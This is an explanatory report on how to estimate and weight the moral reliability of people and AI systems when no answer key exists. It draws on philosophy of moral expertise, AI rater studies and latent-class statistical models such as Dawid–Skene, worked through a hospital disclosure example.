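# Estimating the moral reliability of people and AI systems without an answer key

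## Why moral reliability is hard to measure

The moral reliability of a person or an AI system is the share of its moral verdicts that are correct. It matters whenever verdicts conflict and someone has to combine them. Suppose a family asks a hospital to keep a terminal diagnosis from an elderly patient. The hospital consults an AI system, which answers that withholding the diagnosis would be wrong, and a five-person ethics panel, whose members all answer that it would be permissible. A majority vote would favour the panel, but if the AI is right about such questions far more often than any panel member, the vote would ignore that difference. A developer's claim that its AI is "more morally accurate" than people doesn't help the hospital unless someone explains what the phrase means and how the claim was established.

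### From reliability to weight

In this report, a judge is any person, panel or AI system that gives a verdict on a moral question. A judge's reliability is the share of its verdicts that are correct by a stated standard, on a stated range of questions. For example, a judge could be right about 90% of questions on promise-keeping and 60% of questions on end-of-life care, and both figures could change if "correct" meant agreement with a named panel instead of moral truth. Ground truth means correct answers that the tester knows independently of the judges being tested. A judge's weight is how much its verdict counts when someone combines several verdicts.

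For yes/no questions, and judges who err independently of one another, the weight has a standard formula. With p for reliability and ln for the natural logarithm:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The formula follows from how much one verdict should change the administrator's odds. Suppose the administrator initially considers "wrong" and "permissible" equally likely, and a judge has the same chance p of being right whichever answer is correct. The judge will answer "wrong" with probability p if withholding the diagnosis is wrong, and with probability 1 − p if it is permissible. A verdict of "wrong" therefore multiplies the odds of that answer by p/(1 − p), and each further independent verdict multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by that judge's own ratio. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the administrator can add up the weights on each side and choose the answer with the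 larger total. A judge no better than a coin flip gets a weight of zero, and one that is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight because its verdict is evidence for the opposite answer.

In the hospital case, if the AI's reliability is 0.9 and each panel member's is 0.6, the AI has a weight of 2.20 and each panel member has 0.41, or 2.03 for all five. The AI narrowly outweighs the panel, with about a 54% chance of being right. If its reliability is really 0.7, its weight drops to 0.85, three panel members are enough to outweigh it, and its chance of being right against all five is about 24%. Changing this one estimate reverses the administrator's decision. Errors in p also change the weight more near the top of the scale. Raising an estimate from 0.90 to 0.99 more than doubles the weight, from 2.20 to 4.60, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.59 adds only 0.36.

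A single figure for p can also hide a lopsided judge. A confusion matrix, which is a table of how often a judge gives each verdict for each correct answer, brings this out. Here is one for an imaginary judge who seldom condemns anything:

| Correct answer | Judge answers "wrong" | Judge answers "permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | 40% |
| Permissible | 5% | 95% |

If the two kinds of question are equally common, this judge is right 77.5% of the time. But its condemnations should get a weight of ln(0.60/0.05), or 2.48, and its approvals a weight of only ln(0.95/0.40), or 0.86. These figures are easy to calculate from the percentages in the table, but filling in the table requires someone who knows the correct answers.

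### The missing track record

In most fields, people estimate reliability from past performance. The philosopher Sarah McGrath said on Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast (in the episode *Sarah McGrath*) that anyone can test a weather app by going outside, without a second app or any knowledge of meteorology. When a utilitarian and a Kantian disagree about what someone ought to do, she sees no comparable test. An observer has to use their own moral judgment to decide who is right, and that judgment is not an independent check.

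In 2007, Michael Cholbi named one form of this difficulty the credentials problem. He defines a moral expert as someone who "very reliably, though not necessarily infallibly" gives correct moral advice. Lackey (2018) quotes this definition in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, and it is close to high reliability in the sense above. Cholbi grants that such people may exist, and even that they can recognise one another. The problem is how anyone else can recognise them. As Nguyen reconstructs the argument in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, a moral expert produces sound advice and good conduct, but seeing that they are sound and good takes moral discernment. Listening to the expert's reasons does not help, because telling good moral reasons from bad ones takes discernment too. So people who lack this discernment, and therefore need an expert, cannot identify one.

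McGrath's argument is about public disputes more than private advice. She wrote in 2008 that it helps to have an independent check, "one not itself subject to significant controversy", to tell who is getting things right in a field, and that morality has none. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, develops another part of her case, that training cannot replace the missing check because philosophers have examined moral questions at great length without converging. McGrath allows that some people may be much better than others at answering moral questions, but she claims that nobody can now identify them, including the experts themselves.

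Giving everyone the same weight is itself an estimate of p, and nobody has checked it. Sherman uses his own views to show how much it commits a person to. He has doubts about human cloning but sees nothing inherently wrong with it, while a Gallup poll of Americans found a large majority against it. If he must regard every respondent as no less credible than himself, he has to reverse his view and hold the new one with great confidence. He suspects that a worldwide count would also go against same-sex marriage. Under the formula, when 100 independent judges with a reliability of 0.6 split 60 to 40, the odds in favour of the majority are more than 3,000 to 1. Real voters are nowhere near independent, which makes such confidence even less deserved.

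Many respectable fields are opaque to outsiders, but morality may also lack any link to a field whose results outsiders can check. Nguyen calls a domain subtle if it offers no test whose result an inexpert person can read, and isolated if it has no link to a domain with such a test. Particle physics is subtle but not isolated. Nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works, so a working reactor gives outsiders reason to trust the physics. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this process indirect calibration. Nguyen calls a domain that is both subtle and isolated a "cognitive island", where only people who already have expertise can recognise it in others. He thinks morality and aesthetics are among the most likely examples, though he does not insist that either is a perfect one. If success on nonmoral questions turned out to correlate with moral reliability, it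 would provide a rough version of such a link.

On a cognitive island, a person has to choose advisers using the same moral judgment that needs correcting. Someone with a decent moral sense may choose well, but a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an adviser who makes his views worse, and will take the agreement as confirmation. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it doesn't require laziness or bad faith. A conscientious person can fall into one by checking her views against those of people she trusts.

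Suppose a woman rates advisers by how often they agree with her on yes/no questions. She is right with probability r, an adviser is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is rp + (1 − r)(1 − p). If r is 0.7, an adviser with a reliability of 0.9 agrees with her 66% of the time and one with 0.6 agrees 54% of the time, so she ranks them correctly. If r is 0.4, those rates become 42% and 48%, and an adviser who is right only 30% of the time beats both with 54%. Her ranking is correct only if r is above one half, which she has no outside means of checking. Even if r is 0.7, she will rank an adviser who repeats all her mistakes above one who is never wrong, because the first agrees with her every time and the second only 70% of the time. An administrator who trusts an AI system because its answers sound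 right is using the same test.

Nguyen thinks the lone advice-seeker has ways of coping, but he is much more pessimistic about a "public license", his term for a method of evaluating experts that all parties to a dispute accept. He concludes that no such license is possible as long as morality is an island and disagreement runs deep, because people with different moral sensibilities will rank the candidates differently. This matters for the hospital administrator, who needs weights that she can defend to the people she overrules.

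### How far the replies go

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, objects to the demand for an independent check on an adviser's moral judgment. A person who cannot independently check her friend's moral judgment cannot independently check her own either, so the missing check gives her no reason to prefer her own. People also don't demand such a check in other areas. Nobody can assess another person's eyesight without relying on her own senses, or assess someone's mathematics without doing some mathematics or trusting others who have. In Sliwa's view, a person needs only a reason to think that the adviser is reliable on the question at hand, and such reasons are easy to find. The adviser may have no stake in the outcome, or may have more practice at noticing a particular kind of wrong, as someone from a large family may be quicker to notice unfairness.

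This seems right about ordinary advice, but it helps the administrator less. Sliwa holds that testimony is not a reliable source of belief on controversial questions, because another, equally sensible friend would have given the opposite answer. She compares this to buying a supposed Monet when art experts disagree about whether it is genuine. An AI and a panel are likely to disagree on just these controversial questions. Also, having some reason to call a judge reliable is not nearly enough to tell whether the judge's reliability is 0.9 or 0.7.

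Nguyen replies to Cholbi that hardly anybody is a complete moral novice. Most people have some moral competence and need some help, and they can use their competence to decide whose help to trust. He imagines a man who is generally perceptive but knows that he misjudges racially sensitive matters. The man can confirm that a friend judges well on topics they both see clearly, and then trust the friend on racially sensitive ones. Someone can even come to regard an adviser as better than herself if the adviser keeps producing arguments that she rejects at first and later accepts. McGrath similarly argues that if one person has usually come to accept another's view after further reflection, it becomes reasonable to expect the same in their current disagreements. But a gifted persuader would build up the same record. Nguyen notes, in discussing the philosopher Alvin Goldman's work on choosing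 between experts, that debating skill is an imperfect sign of expertise.

Another response is to check moral advice against its consequences. McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that people are not completely without feedback about morality; unrest in a society, for instance, is some evidence that the society is unjust. Philosophers have used the same idea to design a test for individual advisers. An observer finds people who began to act on an adviser's advice while nothing else significant changed in their lives, and sees whether their lives then went better or worse. Given ordinary background knowledge about how people fare, an improvement suggests that the advice was correct. If that happens in a high proportion of cases, the best explanation is that the adviser has moral knowledge. The observer has to do a little moral reasoning to interpret the results, but it is so elementary that the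 adviser would still be useful.

The procedure suits a close-knit community in which neighbours know one another's affairs. An AI system that advises thousands of people would supply far more cases, and a researcher could assign advice at random to rule out other causes. Scoring the results would still be difficult, because people can suffer for doing right and benefit from doing wrong, and bad advice may hurt someone whose life nobody is tracking. In the hospital case, a patient who never hears the diagnosis may spend her last months content. The original disagreement between the AI and the panel is about whether contentment that rests on deception counts as a good result.

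Evidence of error can be easier to find than evidence of accuracy. Sherman recounts an exchange in which McGrath conceded that abolitionists had good reason to think their opponents' moral judgment less trustworthy, because money from the slave trade had probably skewed it. Sherman observes that no independent check establishes that financial interests distort moral views, but that they distort other kinds of views, which gives us strong reason to infer that they distort moral ones too. McGrath then asked whether anyone can name a current controversy in which one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman tentatively argues that the disputes over same-sex marriage and the equality of women qualify.

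How people prepare for moral decisions also gives some evidence about their reliability. In *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, Lohmar (2021) points out that people who face a hard moral decision gather facts, compare cases and look for bias in themselves because they expect to judge better afterwards; otherwise the effort would be pointless. He argues that moral philosophers have the same advantages to a greater degree, and so are more reliable than the average person. McGrath replies to arguments of this type that philosophers with all these advantages still contradict one another. She has a point, because when a group splits evenly on a yes/no question, half of its members are wrong, whatever their training. Lohmar also notes that a judge could be more reliable than a badly biased average person and still do worse than chance. He doubts that people are that biased. But the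 possibility matters for claims about AI, because showing that a system is more accurate than people does not by itself establish whether its judgments should get positive or negative weight.

Without an answer key, an estimate of p has to draw on indirect evidence:

- how often judges agree with one another, and on which questions;
- how well they predict the answers that other judges will give;
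- how close their verdicts come to the considered judgments of experts, meaning verdicts that experts reach with good information and time to reflect;
- whether their verdicts stay the same when only morally irrelevant details change;
- how they perform on questions that do have known answers, including nonmoral ones.

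## Choosing what counts as a correct moral judgment

Before the hospital can use any of this evidence, it has to decide which standard a correct verdict must match. Suppose the AI system and the ethics panel each answer the same 100 cases. The AI matches a national ethics committee's published answers on 90 of them, and the panel matches on 80. But when someone works out what a utilitarian should say about each case, the AI matches those answers on 60 and the panel on 75. The AI is more accurate than the panel by the first standard and less accurate by the second, so nobody can check a claim that it is "more accurate" until the developer names a standard.

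Researchers who test language models have used many standards. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral abilities of these models and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with some reference, which could be anything from crowd workers' labels to expert opinion. Five standards cover most of what people mean by moral accuracy:

| Standard | What a tester can observe | What counts as an error | Could a majority be wrong? | Could all experts be wrong? |
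|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral truth, independent of opinion | Only indirect signs | A false verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Ideal reflection | How verdicts change with more information and thought | A verdict that would not survive full reflection | Yes | Yes, if none has reflected enough |
| Settled view of a named community or panel | The group's answers | Departing from the group's view | Yes, unless its view defines the group's | Yes, unless they are the panel |
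| Correct application of a stated theory | What the theory implies, given the facts | Misapplying the theory | Yes | Yes, but only about what the theory implies |
| Perceived quality | Raters' scores | A low score | Not if the majority are the raters | Yes, if the raters disagree with them |

When most people call a moral view mistaken, they mean that it conflicts with moral truth. If slavery was wrong in societies where nearly everyone accepted it, then nearly everyone there was mistaken, and no opinion survey would have revealed it. But a tester cannot check a verdict directly against moral truth, so a claim of accuracy by this standard always depends on an assumption about which observable things correlate with that truth.

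The ideal reflection standard uses the verdict someone would reach under ideal conditions in place of the truth. In a well-known 1952 version, the philosopher Roderick Firth imagined an observer who knows all the nonmoral facts, can picture them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Researchers can't interview such an observer, but they can give people more facts and more time and record which verdicts they drop. However, nobody can tell when reflection is complete. Two people who start from different values might also still disagree however long they reflect, and the tester then has to choose whose reflection counts.

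A named group's view is much easier to observe, which is why expert panels are a common working standard. But a group does not always have a single view. Suppose three panel members vote on three questions: whether a patient would want to know her diagnosis, whether withholding it would be wrong if she would want to know, and whether withholding it is wrong. Ann answers yes to all three. Ben thinks the patient would want to know, but that this would not make withholding wrong. Carla thinks withholding would be wrong if the patient wanted to know, but that she would not want to. Each member is consistent, yet the panel accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, each time by two votes to one. An AI that calls withholding wrong disagrees with the panel's vote on that question but agrees with what the panel's premises imply. Snoswell and colleagues give this kind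 of problem as one reason not to treat a crowd's combined judgments as ground truth.

MedEthEx, an early AI adviser on medical ethics, avoided the problem of moral disagreement because it learned from a single ethicist's answers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) points out that it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. It could at best approximate what one ethicist would say, and another might have said something else.

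Even when a group's view is clear, the score depends on how the tester measures closeness to it. Matthew Grizzard and his colleagues compared two ChatGPT models' predictions with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the predictions correlated highly with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. A correlation can stay high even if a model rates every bad act as worse than people do, because it measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The score also depends on which questions the tester chooses. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models agree with people on dilemmas where most people agree with one another, but fail to capture the range of views where people are divided. A test of mostly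 consensus cases will therefore give a model a higher score than it would get on the cases that reach an ethics panel.

Applying a stated theory is more like solving a mathematics problem. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) includes 150 examples that test whether models can reason under five ethical theories. It reports results for act utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. A utilitarian verdict on the hospital case depends on how the patient and her family will actually fare, so a wrong prediction can make the verdict wrong even if the reasoning is good. Every expert could make the same wrong prediction. But nobody could use such a test to show that utilitarianism itself is mistaken. Two models with perfect scores, one on utilitarianism and one on Kantian ethics, could still give the hospital opposite advice.

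Perceived quality is how good a verdict, or the reasoning behind it, seems to raters. These ratings are easy to collect, and they are the basis for several well-known claims that AI outdoes people morally.

Snoswell and colleagues would look for ground truth only in extreme cases. Otherwise, they would ask whether a judge is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it gives adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are reasonable ones. This approach suits questions on which sensible people differ. It is less useful to the administrator, because if "wrong" and "permissible" are both within the range, she still has no reason to prefer the AI's answer to the panel's. It also requires someone to decide where the range ends.

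### Four readings of "accurate"

Philosophers disagree about whether there is any moral truth for a verdict to match, and this changes what a claim of moral accuracy means.

Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, "the AI is more accurate than people" means that more of its verdicts are true. The best argument for realism is that people already reason this way. The administrator is trying to find out what she ought to do, not what she and her colleagues happen to approve of, and she can suspect that they are all wrong. But it is hard to explain how anyone's verdicts come to match such facts. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection strongly influenced human values, and that if moral truth is independent of those values, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the two to match. An AI that learned its morals from human writing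 would have the same problem. Many realists answer that people can correct their inherited values by reasoning, as they correct naive beliefs in mathematics.

Constructivists think that moral answers are correct because a suitable procedure or standpoint would produce them. In John Rawls's version, the principles of justice are those that people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. An AI is then accurate if its verdicts match those the procedure would produce. For constructivists of this kind, something like ideal reflection is what moral truth consists in, rather than just a substitute for it. On this view, a whole society can be wrong even if there are no moral facts independent of every human point of view. But philosophers disagree about the right procedure, and anyone who rejects the chosen one will also reject the accuracy figure based on it.

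Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes or plans and do not describe moral facts. To call a lie wrong is to disapprove of it, or to plan not to tell it. Simon Blackburn, among others, argues that talk of moral accuracy still makes sense on this view. Someone who calls the AI more accurate is endorsing its verdicts or its way of reaching them, and someone who says "I might be wrong" is allowing that an improved version of her outlook would drop the view. Expressivists can explain why moral views move people to act, and why two people can agree on every fact about the patient and still disagree about what to tell her. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that Blackburn can explain how other people could be fundamentally mistaken but not how he himself could be, because a view that would survive every improvement to his outlook could not count as mistaken. If expressivists are right,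 a tester's claim that a person or an AI is morally accurate is partly a moral stance, which someone with other commitments can reject without overlooking any evidence.

Error theorists agree with realists about what moral judgments mean, but think they are false. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that calling an act wrong implies an objective requirement not to do it, and that no such requirements exist. In its favour, his view explains why moral disagreement persists and why nobody has found an independent check on moral judgments, without positing facts unlike any others. But if the view is correct, comparing AI and people by the standard of moral truth is pointless, because every condemnation is false whoever makes it. If "permissible" meant only "not wrong", a judge who called every act permissible would always be right.

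All four views can still agree about some measurements. An error theorist can accept that an AI matches a named panel on 90% of cases, applies Kant's theory correctly or pleases its raters, because these are ordinary facts. A developer who names one of these standards makes a claim that others can test without first settling what morality is. The hospital would still need a reason to act on the result, and the four views disagree about what that reason could be.

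### What raters' scores measure

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the best-known claims that an AI outdoes a moral expert. The Decoder describes its two studies in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In one, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by other people and by GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. The participants rated the model's explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its assessments more often, though the differences were small. In the other, 900 participants rated advice on 50 ethical dilemmas, some of it written by GPT-4o and some by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". GPT-4o got higher ratings for moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy,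 but the two did not differ significantly on nuance. Maximilian Maier, who researches biases in AI moral advice, told PsyPost in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that this lead was also slight, and warned that such ratings don't mean the advice is sounder.

According to The Decoder's headline, GPT-4o has better moral reasoning than human experts, and the preprint by Dillion and colleagues had a similar title. The published title includes the word "perceived," which limits the claim to how raters judged the advice. The raters scored GPT-4o's advice on these dilemmas higher than Appiah's. That would be evidence about moral truth only if raters tend to prefer correct advice, and testing this would require an answer key, which nobody has.

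Earlier studies had similar designs. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared advice from GPT-4 and Appiah and found no significant difference in how useful raters thought it was. A later article, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), gives the figures. On a seven-point scale, the AI's advice on 20 dilemmas scored 0.11 points higher, or about a twelfth of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.26 points in Appiah's favour to 0.48 in the AI's, which makes a large difference in either direction unlikely but does not prove that the two were equal. When participants had to choose between the two pieces of advice, they picked the AI's 57% of the time.

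*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) paired the best of 68 undergraduates' answers about ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, with answers from GPT-4. Then 286 US adults, who did not know that an AI had written any of the passages, compared each pair on ten qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. They preferred the AI's passages overall. The effect size (r) was large, at 0.64, but it reflects how consistently participants leaned towards the AI rather than how far. The median participant scored 1.4 on a scale where 10 would mean preferring the AI in every pair. Both passages about the robbery called it wrong, so participants could not have preferred one for having the correct verdict.

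Newer systems have replaced all of these models, so the scores are out of date, but the objections to this kind of measurement still apply. The most obvious is that raters may be rewarding good writing. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published response to Aharoni and colleagues, makes this argument in its title. In Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324. When participants later learned that a computer had written half of the passages, 70% said the two kinds differed in word choice, and 70% said they differed in length. Aharoni and colleagues had noted in their original article that style and content may be hard to separate, because people use word choice to work out what a message means. Text analysis also found more moral and positive language in GPT-4o's advice than in Appiah's,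 which may explain part of GPT-4o's lead but not all of it.

Meincke and colleagues tried to remove the difference in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. In their main experiment, participants who did not know the source still preferred the AI's advice 53.7% of the time. This suggests that an unfamiliar style is not the whole explanation, but they concede that participants were judging the substance and the writing together. A better test would present the same verdict in two styles, and opposite verdicts in the same style, to see whether style or verdict affects the ratings.

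There is some evidence that good writing can support either verdict. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT in different words whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Its answers were all well phrased, but some supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. Raters could give high marks to answers on both sides, though at most one side is correct.

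Meincke and colleagues also object that earlier studies used lay raters, who might miss subtle flaws in an argument, so they recruited MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy. The panel chose the AI's advice 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of its members took part in that comparison. That is too few to rule out a clear preference among experts for either source, so the result doesn't answer the objection. Meincke and colleagues also note that GPT-4o's training data overlapped in time with some of the columns that Dillion and colleagues used, whereas all of their own dilemmas appeared after GPT-4's release.

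Ratings also depend on what raters believe about the source. When Meincke and colleagues told participants which advice came from the AI, the share who preferred the AI's advice fell from 53.7% to 46.8%, although the advice was the same. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that people agreed less with judgments they believed an AI had written, regardless of who actually wrote them. A claim about perceived quality therefore has to specify who the raters were and what they knew. Under the other four standards, whether a verdict is correct doesn't depend on how its source is labeled.

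### Performance, competence and new cases

A high score by any of these standards applies to the cases in the test, but the hospital wants to know whether the next family's request will be judged well. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes two abilities that a good score might indicate. Moral performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and coauthor of the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026) that talk of AI "moral expertise" presumes a capacity for which no tests yet exist.

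The difference matters most when new cases are unlike the old ones. A model that classifies every deception as wrong scores 90% on a test in which 90% of the deceptions are wrong. If only half of the deceptions that families propose to the hospital are wrong, the same model is right half the time, and the weight it deserves falls from 2.20 to zero. A model that took account of the reasons why deception is usually wrong would do better, because it could recognise when those reasons are missing. In May's example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine as part of a surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether someone lies on a Monday or a Tuesday.

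Haas and colleagues see three obstacles to testing for competence. A model may imitate moral reasoning from its training data, which they call the facsimile problem. Published dilemmas are especially vulnerable to this because models may have seen both the questions and the commentary on them. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations at once, and some moral norms differ between cultures. They recommend using cases that no model has seen, including adversarial ones, and variations that change one relevant or irrelevant detail at a time. They argue that competence is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

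That seems right for unfamiliar cases, but competence is neither necessary nor sufficient for high reliability. If the hospital tested the AI on a large random sample of its own cases, and future cases were similar, the score would predict its future performance well even if the AI were only imitating. A judge can also consider everything relevant and still weigh it badly.

A test of competence also needs a standard, because someone has to say which considerations are relevant. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scores how well models identify and weigh the morally relevant features of a case. It uses ethicists' answers as the baseline, so the test still relies on a particular group's view. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes to measure competence by structural conditions, without a human baseline. Neither approach would settle the hospital's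 disagreement if the AI and the panel differ over whether the family's wishes are a reason at all to withhold the diagnosis.

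## Estimating reliability from patterns of agreement

Agreement is the easiest evidence about reliability to collect, because it only requires several judges to answer the same questions. A single agreement rate is of little use, because the woman who rated advisers by agreement couldn't use it to check her own reliability. With a third judge, she can use the agreement rates among all three to work out how reliable each of them is, including herself, although one ambiguity remains.

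### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose the AI system, a physician and a chaplain answer the same long list of yes/no moral questions. The AI agrees with the physician on 74% of them and with the chaplain on 66%, while the physician and the chaplain agree on 62%. Assume that each judge is equally likely to err whichever answer is correct. Assume also conditional independence, which means that once the correct answer is fixed, one judge's error says nothing about another's. (This often fails among judges who learned from the same sources.)

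The agreement rate for any two judges follows the same formula as for the woman and her adviser:

a12 = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

The formula becomes simpler with e = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for a coin flipper and −1 for a judge who is always wrong:

2 × a12 − 1 = e1 × e2

The three agreement rates therefore give the administrator products of 0.48 for the AI and the physician, 0.32 for the AI and the chaplain, and 0.24 for the physician and the chaplain. The administrator can use these products to estimate each reliability without looking up any correct answers. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of the AI's e, which is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So the AI's e is 0.8 and its reliability is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 by 0.8 gives the physician an e of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.8. Dividing 0.32 by 0.8 gives the chaplain an e of 0.4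 and a reliability of 0.7.

With only two judges, the agreement rate gives one equation with two unknown reliabilities. An agreement rate of 74% fits reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, but also 1.0 and 0.74, or about 0.85 each.

The method needs many questions. With 100, each agreement rate has a standard error of about five percentage points. If the physician and the chaplain happened to agree on 57 questions instead of 62, the same arithmetic would give the AI a reliability of 1.02, which is impossible. With 2,500 questions, which a hospital panel could take decades to see, the standard error is about one point. A one-point error in the physician and chaplain's agreement rate would leave the AI's estimate between 0.88 and 0.92.

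### The Dawid–Skene model

Many judges make one kind of error more often than another. The imaginary judge who seldom condemned anything, for example, missed 40% of wrongs but raised few false alarms. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposed a model that can handle such judges. In the paper's example, five anaesthetists had rated 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and nobody knew the correct ratings.

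Theirs is a latent-class model, meaning that it treats the correct answers as unobserved and infers them together with each judge's error rates. It assumes that every question has one correct answer, and that each possible answer k is correct for some share of the questions, its base rate π(k). Every judge j has a confusion matrix, with θj(y | k) as the probability of verdict y when k is correct. Given the correct answer, the judges err independently. If someone knew the base rates and the matrices, Bayes' rule would give the probability that k is the correct answer to a particular question:

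P(k | verdicts) = π(k) × Πj θj(yj | k) / Σm [π(m) × Πj θj(yj | m)]

Here yj is judge j's verdict, Π multiplies across the judges, and Σ adds up the same product for every possible answer m.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give a numerical example about labelling data, which works just as well for moral verdicts. Suppose 20% of the acts in question are wrong. The first judge condemns 75% of wrong acts and 40% of permissible ones, the second condemns 65% and 30%, and the third condemns 90% and 20%. The first two call an act wrong and the third calls it permissible. The two products are:

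- wrong: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- permissible: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The act has only an 11% probability of being wrong, although two of the three judges condemned it. This is partly because few acts are wrong. But even if half were, the probability would be only 34%, since the first two judges often condemn permissible acts and the third rarely fails to condemn a wrong one.

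The administrator starts without any of these rates. Dawid and Skene estimate them with a loop known as the EM (expectation–maximization) algorithm, which they describe as "slow but sure". In its usual form it runs as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each question as a provisional answer.
2. Count how often each provisional answer occurs, and how often each judge gives each verdict when that answer is correct. These counts provide the first base rates and confusion matrices.
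3. Put the rates into the formula above to get new probabilities for the answers to each question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing. A question with a 70% probability of "wrong" now counts as 0.7 of a wrong act and 0.3 of a permissible one.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) shows how much the later rounds can change the estimates. Three experienced readers checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The table compares the starting estimates, which treat the majority as correct, with the final ones.

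| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases missed, majority as key | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Cases missed, after fitting | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| False alarms, majority as key | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| False alarms, after fitting | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

The majority vote made all three readers look better at finding cases than they probably were, because it classed a man as healthy whenever only one reader saw thickening. Under the fitted rates, a man flagged only by reader 1 has about a 27% chance of having the condition, compared with about 6% for a man flagged only by reader 2, because reader 2 raises more false alarms. These figures are rough. Only about 5% of the men had thickening, so the standard errors of the miss rates run from 11 to 17 percentage points despite the large sample. If few acts in a moral test were wrong, estimates of how often a judge overlooks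 a wrong act would be imprecise for the same reason.

The loop can also produce implausible estimates. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) note in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that it often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A judge with an estimated reliability of 1 would get infinite weight and always overrule the others. Their software avoids this by starting with a mild assumption that each judge is right about 60% of the time, which counts for about as much as eight imaginary ratings.

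*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) applied a related EM method to the moral judgments of several language models. The experimenters added an unreliable model, Random01, to a group of four. When they simply averaged the judgments, Random01 was closest to the collective opinion, but the EM method gave it notably low scores. Such a judge is easy to detect because its answers don't match anyone else's, while judges who make systematic errors are much harder to detect.

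### What identifies the model

A model is identified if enough data would determine its parameters. For yes/no questions and three judges, the Dawid–Skene model has seven parameters: one base rate and two error rates for each judge. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and because the shares of the eight patterns must add up to 100%, only seven can vary freely, which is just enough information to estimate the seven parameters. With two judges, there are five parameters but only three free shares, which is too little information.

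With exactly three judges, the model has as many parameters as free cells, so the data can't be used to check its assumptions. With four judges, it has nine parameters and fifteen free cells, leaving six to test whether the model fits. Walter and Irwig recommend three to five observers as a compromise between information and computing effort, though they warn that a test of fit may have little power to detect a problem.

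Estimating reliability with only two judges requires information beyond their answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify programmers' comments. It started its iterative estimate from 400 human labels and included a prior expectation that the models were mostly accurate. Contested moral questions have no comparable set of labels to start from.

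Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, gave another method that needs only two judges, both of whom examine the same two populations. The condition has to be more common in one population than in the other, but neither rate needs to be known. If each judge's error rates are the same in both populations, there are six parameters (four error rates and two base rates) and six free cells, three from each population.

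They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using data from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a study at the Missouri State Sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were truly positive, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In an earlier study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by bacterial culture, the Mantoux missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%. The differences are well within the margin of error, so here the method estimated the tests' miss rates roughly correctly without an answer key.

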